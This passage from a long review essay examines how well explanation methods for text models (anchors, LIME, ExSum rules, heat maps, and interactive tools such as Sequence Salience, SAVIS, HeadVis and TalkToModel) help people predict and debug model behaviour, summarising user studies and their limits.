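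The samples are also small. If half the students used each method, 13 students made 130 predictions per condition on the table tasks, and the 97.8% figure for one anchor on rearrest comes from about 32 answers. The round without explanations always came first, so some of the later improvement could come from practice. In a poll, 21 of the 26 students preferred anchors.

None of the tasks involved a text heat map. The tables may also favour rules, because *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), which introduced a forerunner of the method, describes the income data as "good conditions" for it. The model behaved simply on much of that data, and two short rules covered 65% of it.

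### The same comparison on text

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran a stricter test that included text. They asked 32 undergraduates to predict a model's output on film review excerpts or on the income data, before and after seeing explanations. The students had to answer every question. The model was right on only half of the examples, so students couldn't do well by giving the true label. Some questions used new inputs, and others used edited versions of the explained ones.

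| Data | Accuracy without explanations (%) | Change with LIME (points) | Change with anchors (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 62.7 | +1.0 | +1.7 |
| Income | 70.7 | +11.3 | +5.0 |

Only the gain from LIME on income was statistically significant. On text, the margin of error was more than nine points in either direction, so the study can't rule out a moderate benefit from either method.

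When people must predict the model's answer for every input, anchors lose their main advantage, which is that readers can tell when an anchor doesn't apply. Hase and Bansal give the example "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", which the model classified as positive, with "bittersweet" as the anchor. In the edited version, "bittersweet" became "teary", two other words also changed, and the model's answer switched to negative. The anchor doesn't apply to a review without "bittersweet", so the students had to guess. LIME was no better here, since it gave small weights to three of the words that changed.

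Together, the two studies suggest that anchors help people recognise which predictions they can make, but may not help them predict a text model's behaviour in general.

### Rules about the scores

An anchor predicts the label, so it can't test a claim such as "strongly positive words get high scores". Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, propose a framework for that. An ExSum rule has two parts: a condition that picks out words, and a range that should contain their attribution scores. A program then checks every word in a large set of texts and reports three figures:

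- Coverage is the share of all words that meet the condition.
- Validity is the share of those words whose scores fall in the range.
- Sharpness is one minus the share of all word scores that fall in the range, so a wide range has low sharpness.

In the main example, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a RoBERTa model to classify film reviews, and it reached 95.6% accuracy. Each word's score is its SHAP value, rescaled so that the largest absolute value in the test set is 1. In one review "memorable" scores 0.48, and a reader might reasonably conclude that more positive words, such as "flawless", score at least as high. This conclusion can be stated as the rule "words more positive than 'memorable' score between 0.48 and 1".

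| Range for words more positive than "memorable" | Coverage (%) | Validity (%) | Sharpness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 to 1 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 99.8 |
| −0.01 to 1 | 1.6 | 90.4 | 28.6 |

The rule fails for nearly 97% of the words it covers. The reader did notice a real tendency, since very positive words are about 15 times as likely to score that high as words overall, of which only 0.2% do. But the tendency is far too weak to predict the score of the next "flawless". To reach 90% validity, the rule's range must start at −0.01. The rule then means only that very positive words rarely have clearly negative scores, and 71% of all words also fall in that range.

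Anchors have no equivalent of sharpness and would benefit from one. If a model classifies 93% of the altered copies as positive regardless of which words they keep, an anchor with 95% precision adds almost no information.

ExSum also reports that negation words in the RoBERTa model nearly always had negative SHAP scores, whatever the sentiment of the word they modified. Of these scores, 89.5% fell between −1 and 0.002. In the invented classifier, by contrast, the score for "not" changed sign. A reader who expected "not" to support a positive label, as it can in the LIME example, would usually be wrong about the RoBERTa model's SHAP scores.

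Conditions and ranges can also depend on context. Zhou and colleagues studied a BERT model that classifies pairs of questions as paraphrases or not, and wrote a rule for words that appear in both questions. The rule predicts that the LIME scores of the two copies will be close, but not how high they will be. At 90% validity, it allowed a gap of up to 0.07 when the model classified the questions as different, and up to 0.18 when it classified them as paraphrases.

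They compared their 11 rules for this task, some of which take context into account, with a simple dictionary that gives each of more than 2,000 words a range around its average score. On new sentences, the dictionary covered 82.3% of the words with 84.4% validity. The rules covered all of them with 90.0% validity, at almost the same sharpness.

A developer could test a claim about "not bad" in the same way. The rule might be "where 'not' comes directly before a negative adjective, its leave-one-out score is above 0.05". If the rule held in 170 of 200 new reviews, its validity would be 85%, give or take about five points. The reviews that suggested the rule can't be used to test it, because a range fitted to a set of scores will contain most of those scores.

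### What 1, 10 or 30 heat maps are worth

Zhou and colleagues also simulated three kinds of reader who generalise from a few explanations. Each reader turns the scores from a sample of 1, 10 or 30 film reviews into rules. The first starts with an expectation, for example that positive words score above average, and adjusts it to fit the sample. The second uses the range that contains the middle 90% of the sample's scores. The third, the most cautious, sets a separate range for each word in the sample, with a margin of 0.03 on each side.

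This table shows the validity of the resulting rules on 1,910 new sentences, averaged over five random samples.

| Reader's method | Words | 1 review (%) | 10 reviews (%) | 30 reviews (%) | Sharpness with 30 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted expectation | Positive words | 63 | 71 | 66 | 56 |
| Adjusted expectation | Stop words | 58 | 56 | 57 | 55 |
| Middle 90% of scores | Positive words | 45 | 75 | 82 | 26 |
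| Middle 90% of scores | Stop words | 73 | 84 | 86 | 24 |
| One range per word | All words in the sample | 41 | 68 | 78 | 39 |

With a single review, much of the result depended on chance. For positive words, the standard deviation of validity between samples was 25 to 32 points. Readers who started with an expectation hardly improved as they saw more reviews. With ten reviews, only the middle-90% rule for stop words passed 80%. After 30 reviews, the reader with one range per word had over 500 rules, which covered only about half of the words in new sentences.

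Zhou and colleagues blame the first method's low validity on mistaken beliefs, but the method looks better when its sharpness is considered. With 30 reviews, the expectation about positive words held 66% of the time, and a random word would have fallen in the same range 44% of the time. The middle-90% rule for positive words held more often, 82% of the time, mainly because it is less specific. A random word would have passed it 74% of the time.

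Their own summary of the model has nine rules, which they wrote and tuned using 300 reviews. The rules cover every word with 89.4% validity, compared with about 74% for random scores. Writing such a set took them about three hours, using software that tuned the ranges automatically. They fairly call the result a crude understanding, though its coverage and validity are measured. But if SHAP misrepresents the model, a rule can predict the SHAP scores very well and still reveal little about how the model works.

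### Should a heat map hide common words?

Zhou and colleagues tested whether stop words, which here include punctuation marks as well as words such as "the" and "of", have scores near zero, as many readers would expect. Only 64% of the stop words' scores fell between −0.05 and 0.05, so more than a third were not negligible.

Stop words make up nearly half of the words in the reviews, so about one word in six was a stop word with a score outside that range. Some had more influence than words with strong sentiment. Stop words' scores also tended to be positive. Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that masking some of the stop words, as SHAP does, makes a sentence ungrammatical, and the model rates ungrammatical sentences lower. For a developer who cares only about grammatical reviews, part of those scores is therefore a side effect of the method.

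Some displays nonetheless leave out common words. *VISTA* (Ahmed, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from the IT company Infosys that filters out "common or semantically lightweight words" so that only the most influential tokens stand out. This makes a long prompt easier to read, but it removes words before anyone has checked whether the model used them. In the photograph example, the filter could easily have hidden "What", the one word that determined the answer.

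VISTA has a larger problem, because it computes its scores without running the language model. A prompt therefore gets the same map for every model and every answer. VISTA looks up each word in GloVe, a fixed table that represents words as lists of 50 numbers, and adds the lists together. It then removes one word at a time and measures how far the sum changes in direction, length and individual numbers. The word's score is the product of these three measurements. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that GloVe doesn't capture how context changes a word's meaning and that the method has no term for interactions, but they report no test against any model's behaviour.

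Multiplying a large number by two small ones can give a small score, so a map can understate the importance of a word like "not". Ahmed and colleagues expect "not" to have little effect on direction and length but a large effect on the individual numbers, and they present this as a way of giving it proper weight. In their worked example, "The" gets 0.05 for direction and 0.03 for length. If "not" had those values and the example's highest result for individual numbers, 15.67, its score would be 0.02, compared with 10.60 for "AI".

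A safer filter would hide any word with a small measured score, whatever its type, and the caption would include the threshold. A "the" that scores 0.2 would then stay visible.

### Narrow rules and unrealistic texts

Some predictions have no short anchor. In the income data, a model gave one man a 0.57 probability of earning more than $50,000, and almost any change to his record reversed the prediction. The anchor needed nine conditions, including his age group, race, occupation and country. It was precise but applied to hardly anyone else, and readers could learn little from it except that the prediction was a close call. Ribeiro and colleagues say that a LIME explanation may be preferable in such cases, although readers could still wrongly apply it to other cases.

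Two anchors can also conflict. A review containing "not good, but not bad either" satisfies the anchors for both "positive" and "negative". Ribeiro and colleagues consider such conflicts unlikely and suggest raising the precision threshold if they occur.

More seriously, an anchor's precision is measured on the altered copies, which for text may be a poor sample of what people write. The default copies are full of "UNK" tokens, and even the more realistic version keeps the length and grammar of the original sentence. That version would test the "not bad" rule on sentences such as "That story is not bad", but never on "The food was bad and the service was not much better". The rule also applies to this review, because it contains both words, and predicts that the model will output "positive". That prediction is wrong if the model correctly reads the review as negative.

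A developer could fix this by testing the anchor on real texts, for example by collecting 200 new reviews that contain both "not" and "bad" and counting how many the model classifies as positive. If the count is 190, the precision is 95%, give or take three points. If it is 120, the rule needs another condition, probably that the two words are next to each other. The coverage of the final rule is the share of all reviews that meet its conditions.

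### Rules for generated text

Generated text rarely repeats word for word, so a rule can't require the same output. Ribeiro and colleagues avoided this problem in translation by explaining only whether a certain word appears in the output. When an English sentence contained "This", "is" and "question", their system's Portuguese translation contained "Esta", the feminine form of "this". With "problem" instead of "question", it used "Este", because "problem" is masculine in Portuguese. They left explanations of the complete output to future work.

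Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems*, extend this idea to models that answer questions using retrieved documents. Their conditions are whole documents instead of words, and the user supplies a test that every output either passes or fails. In their example, a clinic's system recommends calcium supplements for fatigue after Covid. The test checks whether the recommended treatment is missing from a list of effective ones. The program tries combinations of the three retrieved documents and finds that the system recommends an ineffective treatment whenever the second document is included, so a curator knows to check that document.

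Unlike anchors, these rules must hold for every combination, which is difficult when a model chooses its words partly at random. Suppose that the second document leads to a bad answer 95% of the time. With three documents, four combinations include it, and the rule would pass 81% of the time if each were run once. With ten documents, 512 combinations include it, and the rule would practically never pass. Rorseth and colleagues acknowledge that randomness can make results hard to reproduce when a second language model judges the outputs. A threshold such as "at least 90% of answers", with several runs per combination, would suit generated text better.

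The claim is also limited to one question, because the question stays fixed while the documents vary. Finding out whether the second document causes bad advice on other questions would require a separate test.

ExSum could in principle work on generated text, but Zhou and colleagues tested it only on classifiers. Rules for generated text would have to name the target as well as the input. For the small model that ignored an instruction to avoid commas, a rule might be: "When a prompt forbids commas and the model is about to write one, the word 'commas' has a contrastive score that clearly favours another token." A developer could check this rule at every comma in a few hundred answers. Low validity would show that the missing colour in the heat map was part of a pattern.

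## Do interactive tools prevent these misreadings?

Someone who reads one printed heat map and concludes that "not" always counts against a film can't discover the mistake from that map. With an interactive tool, the same person can type "not bad" and look at the new map. Researchers have built many such tools but have tested few of them on people, with mixed results.

### What the reader can change

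Interactive tools differ mainly in what they let the reader change:

- The input. Cheng, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Large Language Model Behaviors through Interactive Counterfactual Generation and Analysis*, object that many methods treat an explanation as a one-time output. Their tool lets readers alter the text and compare the results, which can reveal that a word's effect depends on its neighbours.
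- The target. Choosing another sentence of the answer produces another map, so the reader is less likely to take one map as an explanation of the whole answer.
- The grouping of tokens. *CafGa* (2025) lets users decide which tokens belong together, so "not bad" can get one score.
- The set of examples. Some tools show the model's behaviour on many texts at once. ExSum's interface, which checks a rule against a whole dataset, is one of them.

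Many tools also have display settings, such as colour strength, which change how a map looks but not the scores behind it.

### Debugging a menu prompt

Sequence Salience is a Google tool for developers who write long prompts. Tenney, Mullins and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience*, demonstrate it on an imaginary restaurant app that advises customers on dishes. The prompt contains three worked examples, each with a customer's tastes, a dish, an analysis and a recommendation. The developer tests it on a customer who can't eat eggs and is considering a Quiche Lorraine. The model, a small version of Google's Gemma, correctly notes that the tart contains eggs, then says that it's worth trying anyway. The developer looks for the cause as follows:

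1. Choose the target by clicking on the recommendation in the model's answer.
2. Choose the grouping, in this case sentences. The tool computes a gradient score for every earlier token and adds up the scores within each sentence.
3. Look for dark sentences. One is the analysis in the second example, which warns that onion soup contains onions, an ingredient that customer dislikes. The next line tells the customer to try the soup anyway, probably because of a copying mistake.
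4. Correct that line and run the prompt again.
5. Compare the versions. The tool can show two maps side by side.

The map coloured the analysis, which was correct, and the developer found the mistake by reading the line below it. Proofreading would have worked just as well for three examples, though the map could save a lot of time with fifty.

After the correction, Tenney and colleagues print the model's answer only for the next version of the prompt, which also tells the model to be clear about dietary restrictions. The model answered "Not suitable for you", but readers can't tell whether the corrected example alone would have been enough.

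In their other case, a model set up a mathematics problem with the right numbers but miscalculated. The map's colour was spread evenly over the earlier answers in the prompt, and the developer suspected that the dataset's calculation annotations were distracting the model. After the developer removed them, the colour was concentrated on the right numbers, but the answer was still wrong. Someone who looked only at the new map might have thought the problem was solved. Tenney and colleagues say that most methods of this kind don't causally predict what a model will do, so the developer has to run the edited prompt and check the answer.

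Grouping also brings back the word-length problem on a larger scale. If each word in a 20-word sentence scores 0.01, the sentence scores 0.20 and looks more important than a one-word instruction that scores 0.15. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge this problem but say it was not a major issue in their own informal use. They report no test with other users. The colour scale also changes with the grouping, so the same shade represents different scores for a word and a paragraph.

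Sequence Salience is part of Google's Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT), a platform for examining models. LIT's development appears to have slowed. In July 2026 its newest package was still *lit-nlp 1.3.1* (2024), released 19 months earlier. Version 1.3 fixed an indexing issue in Sequence Salience and let developers on Google Cloud use LIT's prompt-debugging tools with Gemini, Gemma, Llama and Mistral models, according to *Releases*, the version notes from PAIR, the Google team behind LIT.

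### Attention between sentences

SAVIS replaces the token map with a map of links between sentences. In *A Sentence-Level Visualization of Attention in Large Language Models*, Seo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) show the benefit on a Wikipedia article with 2,233 tokens and 50 sentences. A grid of attention between all pairs of tokens has nearly five million cells, while a grid of sentence pairs has 2,500. Users can hover over a point to read the two sentences it links, or open the token weights for that pair.

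The value for two sentences is the largest attention weight between any token of one and any token of the other, in any layer and any attention head:

ISA(a, b) = max over heads, layers and token pairs of the attention weight

Seo and colleagues chose the maximum because an average would dilute a strong signal from one specialised head. For two sentences of 20 tokens each, there are 400 token pairs, so a model with 144 heads computes 57,600 weights, of which SAVIS displays only the largest. A strong link between two commas could therefore make unrelated sentences look connected. Longer sentences have more token pairs and so more chances to produce such a link.

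The first token of a text is a particular problem because SAVIS's formula doesn't exclude attention to it. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (2019), which describes the token-level tool BertViz, interprets this attention as probably "null attention", the weight a head assigns when it has nothing useful to attend to.

In one case study, public-relations practitioners used Gemma 7B to rate 100 public comments on an American environmental law. One comment began with strong support for the law, but the model gave it a zero for trust. SAVIS showed a value of only 0.06 between that opening sentence and the final rating. The practitioners changed the prompt so that the model reasoned before rating, and average accuracy rose from 77.5% to 94%. However, they appear to have measured the improvement on the same comments they used to find the faults. Asking a model to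 reason first is also a standard remedy that they could have tried without a map.

Seo and colleagues then compared SAVIS with BertViz, with Dodrio (a web tool for exploring attention) and with no visualization. Twenty participants looked for errors and revised the prompt, spending 60 minutes on the policy comments and 60 minutes on 230 Amazon reviews. Each cell gives the average for the comments, then the average for the reviews.

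| Tool | Errors found | Minutes to find an error | Prompt revisions | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAVIS | 7.2 / 7.8 | 7.9 / 7.4 | 2.3 / 3.4 | 88.50 / 84.95 |
| BertViz | 5.3 / 6.1 | 11.5 / 11.6 | 3.5 / 4.3 | 86.25 / 83.70 |
| SAVIS and BertViz | 8.8 / 9.0 | 8.3 / 7.5 | 2.4 / 3.3 | 91.75 / 87.72 |
| Dodrio | 6.9 / 7.4 | 8.8 / 8.3 | 2.5 / 3.4 | 87.75 / 84.46 |
| No visualization | 1.5 / 1.8 | 46.3 / 42.9 | 4.4 / 5.3 | 83.13 / 83.10 |

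Accuracy started at 77.5% for the comments and 82.5% for the reviews. On the comments, participants with any attention display did clearly better than those with none, and combining the sentence and token views gave the best results. SAVIS led Dodrio by less than one percentage point on both sets. The third column adds little to the second, because finding 7.2 errors in an hour means spending about 8.3 minutes on each.

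Seo and colleagues report no significance tests and don't explain how they assigned participants to tools. If each person used one tool, each average comes from about four people. If everyone used all five, they saw the same comments repeatedly, and the order of the tools could have affected the results. Also testing a map with shuffled attention weights would have helped show whether the benefit came from the weights or from reading sentence by sentence.

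### One attention head across many texts

Attention displays usually show what a head does on one text. Anthropic's HeadVis shows what a head does on examples from a broad dataset, grouped by how strongly the head attends. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) uses the tool to re-examine an early-layer head in Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier research had found that this head helps the model keep track of line width by attending from one line break to the previous one.

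That turned out to be one of the head's three behaviours. The model splits years such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second part to the first. The head often does the same with long words, for example from "ability" back to "interpret" in "interpretability". A researcher who had seen the head only on line breaks would have described its behaviour in those texts accurately but been wrong about what it does in general.

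Luger and colleagues checked whether the three behaviours also differ in the head's internal activity. They took the activity on the strongest token pairs and reduced it to a few dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. The behaviours formed separate clusters. The researchers treat these clusters as a source of hypotheses, not proof, since showing data in only a few dimensions can make groups look more separate than they are.

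Even the dataset view did not show one of the head's limits. Its examples suggested that the head handles every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers substituted different years into a fixed prompt, one at a time, the head attended strongly only to years up to 1986. A developer could run the same kind of test on a word in a heat map by varying the input systematically.

A second head shows why a coloured token may not be the original source of an influence. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase, with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to the position of that "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. A filter for common words would have hidden the "a", and a reader who saw it in dark red would probably have dismissed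 it as noise.

Luger and colleagues present case studies by experienced researchers, not a test with users. They also concede that they only partly understand this second head. They relied on typing in their own sentences to work out what it does, but the open-source version doesn't let users do that.

### Do people make better decisions?

*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021), the largest study of the question, found no gain in accuracy from interactive explanations. It included three tasks, each with 1,296 crowd workers. In the text task, people read short biographies and chose one of five professions. The static version showed the model's prediction and highlighted the ten most important words. In the interactive version, people could also delete any word to see whether the prediction changed, adjust the number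 of highlighted words, and search a table of word weights. In the other two tasks, people predicted whether a defendant would violate the terms of release or reoffend, and the interactive version let them change details such as age or prior arrests.

Each participant made 20 predictions after a short training phase. With the biographies, people who saw the model's predictions did better than people who had no help during the test, but they did no better with the interactive version than with the static one. With the defendants, none of the versions made a significant difference. Interaction also didn't make people less likely to follow the model when it was wrong.

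This is good evidence that adding a few controls doesn't automatically improve decisions. It is much weaker evidence about misreadings that come from context, because the model simply added up a fixed weight for each word. Deleting words could therefore never reveal a case like "not bad". The participants also had to judge people rather than predict the model's behaviour, so they could have learned something about the model without making better judgements.

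More favourable results come from conversational tools, which let people ask about a model in ordinary language. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes one for models that work with tables. A language model translates each question into a command, a program runs the command, and the answer appears in a fixed template. The answers are therefore computed, but if the translation is wrong, users can get a correct answer to a question they didn't ask. The best translator matched the correct command exactly for 76.8% of test questions about diabetes.

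In the user study, 45 health workers and 13 machine-learning specialists worked through ten questions about a diabetes model, five with TalkToModel and five with a popular point-and-click dashboard. The health workers answered 86.2% of the questions with TalkToModel and got 91.8% of those right. With the dashboard, they answered 74.7% and got 66.1% of those right. Counting unanswered questions as failures, they got 79% right with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard. For the specialists, the figures were 94% and 46%.

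These are large differences, but both tools are interactive, so the study can't show that interaction beats a printed explanation. The questions mostly required looking things up, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for one patient. Nearly half of the health workers' mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions that took several steps to answer, both about the most important features for one prediction. TalkToModel made the information easier to find, but people can find the right score and still misread what it means for the next patient.

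*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) reports a newer experiment in which people looked for errors in a language model's step-by-step reasoning. They identified the exact wrong step 85.2% of the time with iGraph, an interactive graph, and 66.1% of the time with ordinary written reasoning. Finding a specific error is closer to what a developer does with a heat map. But iGraph changes the layout as well as adding interaction, so a static graph might have produced some of the gain.

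### Do they work faster?

The effect on speed depends on what the tool replaces. Slack and colleagues found that users took a median of 76.3 seconds per question with TalkToModel and 158.8 with the dashboard. TalkToModel was faster because users didn't have to search through menus. People were also faster on average with iGraph and the other interactive formats, but those differences weren't statistically significant.

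In the study by Liu and colleagues, participants in the interactive conditions spent about 12 minutes on the task, compared with about 7 for the others. Some of the others got no help from the model and had a shorter training phase, so the comparison exaggerates the time the controls added. In a pilot with 15 people, participants either hardly touched the controls or played with them excessively. One of them understood how the controls worked but didn't know what to do with them. Liu and colleagues therefore added a demonstration video and reminders to the main experiment.

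### Feeling helped

People often like interactive explanations even when they don't benefit from them. On both defendant tasks, participants with interactive help during the test were more likely to call it useful than those with static help, although their predictions were no better. On the biography task, perceived usefulness did not differ significantly. Liu and colleagues suggest that interaction made an unfamiliar task seem easier.

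Some people can also answer accurately with an interactive tool without preferring it. All 13 specialists in the TalkToModel study correctly answered every question they answered with it, but only 53.8% said they would be more likely to use it than the dashboard. One said they would almost always rather look at the data than get an answer within seconds.

Satisfaction is a poor measure of whether an explanation works. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) compared useful explanations with "placebic" ones, which look like explanations but contain no useful information, and with no explanation. In the test phase, the average error per choice was 2.52 with useful explanations, 2.87 with none and 3.05 with placebic ones. Yet the groups' satisfaction with the practice phase did not differ significantly.

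Readers can also prefer a more distorting display. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025), readers of medical documents judged words highlighted by a classifier's attention weights. For randomised controlled trials, they rated shading as more helpful than bars, with averages of 2.34 and 1.62. But in the experiment by Schuff and colleagues, bars removed the effect of word length, so a team that chose by ratings would choose shading and keep that distortion.

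Conversational tools can increase people's trust faster than their understanding. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) found that people understood an AI system better and trusted it more with a conversational interface than with a dashboard. However, users of both relied too much on the system, and conversations run by language-model agents made this worse. The researchers suspect the same illusion of explanatory depth that Chromik and colleagues looked for in their loan study. Fluent answers to every question probably make it easy for people to overestimate how well they understand the system.

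### Stopping at the map one expected

More controls also give a user more ways to find a map that confirms a belief. Sequence Salience offers five standard groupings and two scoring methods, so each target has at least ten maps. If each sentence is a target, a five-sentence answer has at least fifty. Suppose a person's name has no special influence on the answer, but each map has a 5% chance of highlighting it by accident. If the maps were independent, the chance that at least one would highlight the name would be 40% with ten maps and 92% with fifty. Real maps of one prompt resemble each other, so the true figures would be lower, but still well above 5%.

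Display settings can change how important a token looks without changing its score. In an invented legal prompt, the alleged crime scores 0.60 and the person's name scores 0.15. An auditor who suspects bias could show every score of 0.15 or more in full red, which would make the two look equally important. A vendor who denies bias could hide every score below 0.20, and the name would disappear. *AttViz* (2020), which describes a tool for exploring attention weights, presents changing the scale and aggregation as a way to emphasise different aspects of attention. This helps with exploration, but a reader who sees only the final screenshot can't tell what other settings would have shown.

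Some indirect evidence suggests that interaction can strengthen existing beliefs. Liu and colleagues asked participants which three features had most influenced their own predictions about defendants. In the task on release terms, people who had used interactive explanations named age and type of offence more often, and prior convictions less often, than those who hadn't. In the task on reoffending, they named race and sex more often. Liu and colleagues warn that interaction may reinforce human biases, but they also acknowledge that race was one of the three features most strongly correlated with reoffending in their data, so participants' naming it may partly reflect the data. The study didn't record whether people looked for evidence against particular groups, so it doesn't show that they stopped at a convenient result.

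As a safeguard, the tool could log the input, target, method, grouping and colour scale of every map, and reports could state how many maps the analyst looked at. The interface used by Liu and colleagues already counted the examples on which a participant had tried the interactive controls, so basic logging is practical. A log doesn't stop anyone from choosing a favourite map, but it lets another person find the ones that were left out. TalkToModel chooses the attribution method itself unless the user requests one. It perturbs the features that each method ranks highest and uses the method whose top features change the prediction most. This prevents users from trying several methods and picking the result they like, though it also hides any disagreement between methods.

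A fixed comparison set is a stronger check on general claims. The analyst chooses the prompts and settings before seeing any maps, then reports all the results. When Luger and colleagues suspected that their second head attends to the item that doesn't belong, they generated 185 sentences listing five cities as belonging to one country, with one foreign city in each list. The country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others in 98% of the sentences. A few striking examples would have been much less convincing, especially since many of the real texts didn't clearly fit the pattern. The set must also contain cases that could disprove the claim. For example, fifty reviews with "not bad" can't show whether "not" always supports a positive label.

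The easiest safeguard is to write down a prediction before looking. HeadVis's guide invites readers to guess where a token attends before they hover over it. *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery* (Koonchanok, Tawde and colleagues, 2023) reports that people made fewer false discoveries in data visualizations when they expressed their beliefs first. The benefit may not be the same for heat maps, but a written guess at least makes it harder to claim afterwards that one expected the result. The prediction is more useful if it covers the model's output as well as the colours. In the mathematics case, a developer who predicted only a more focused map would have been right, but one who also predicted a correct answer would have learned that the explanation was incomplete.
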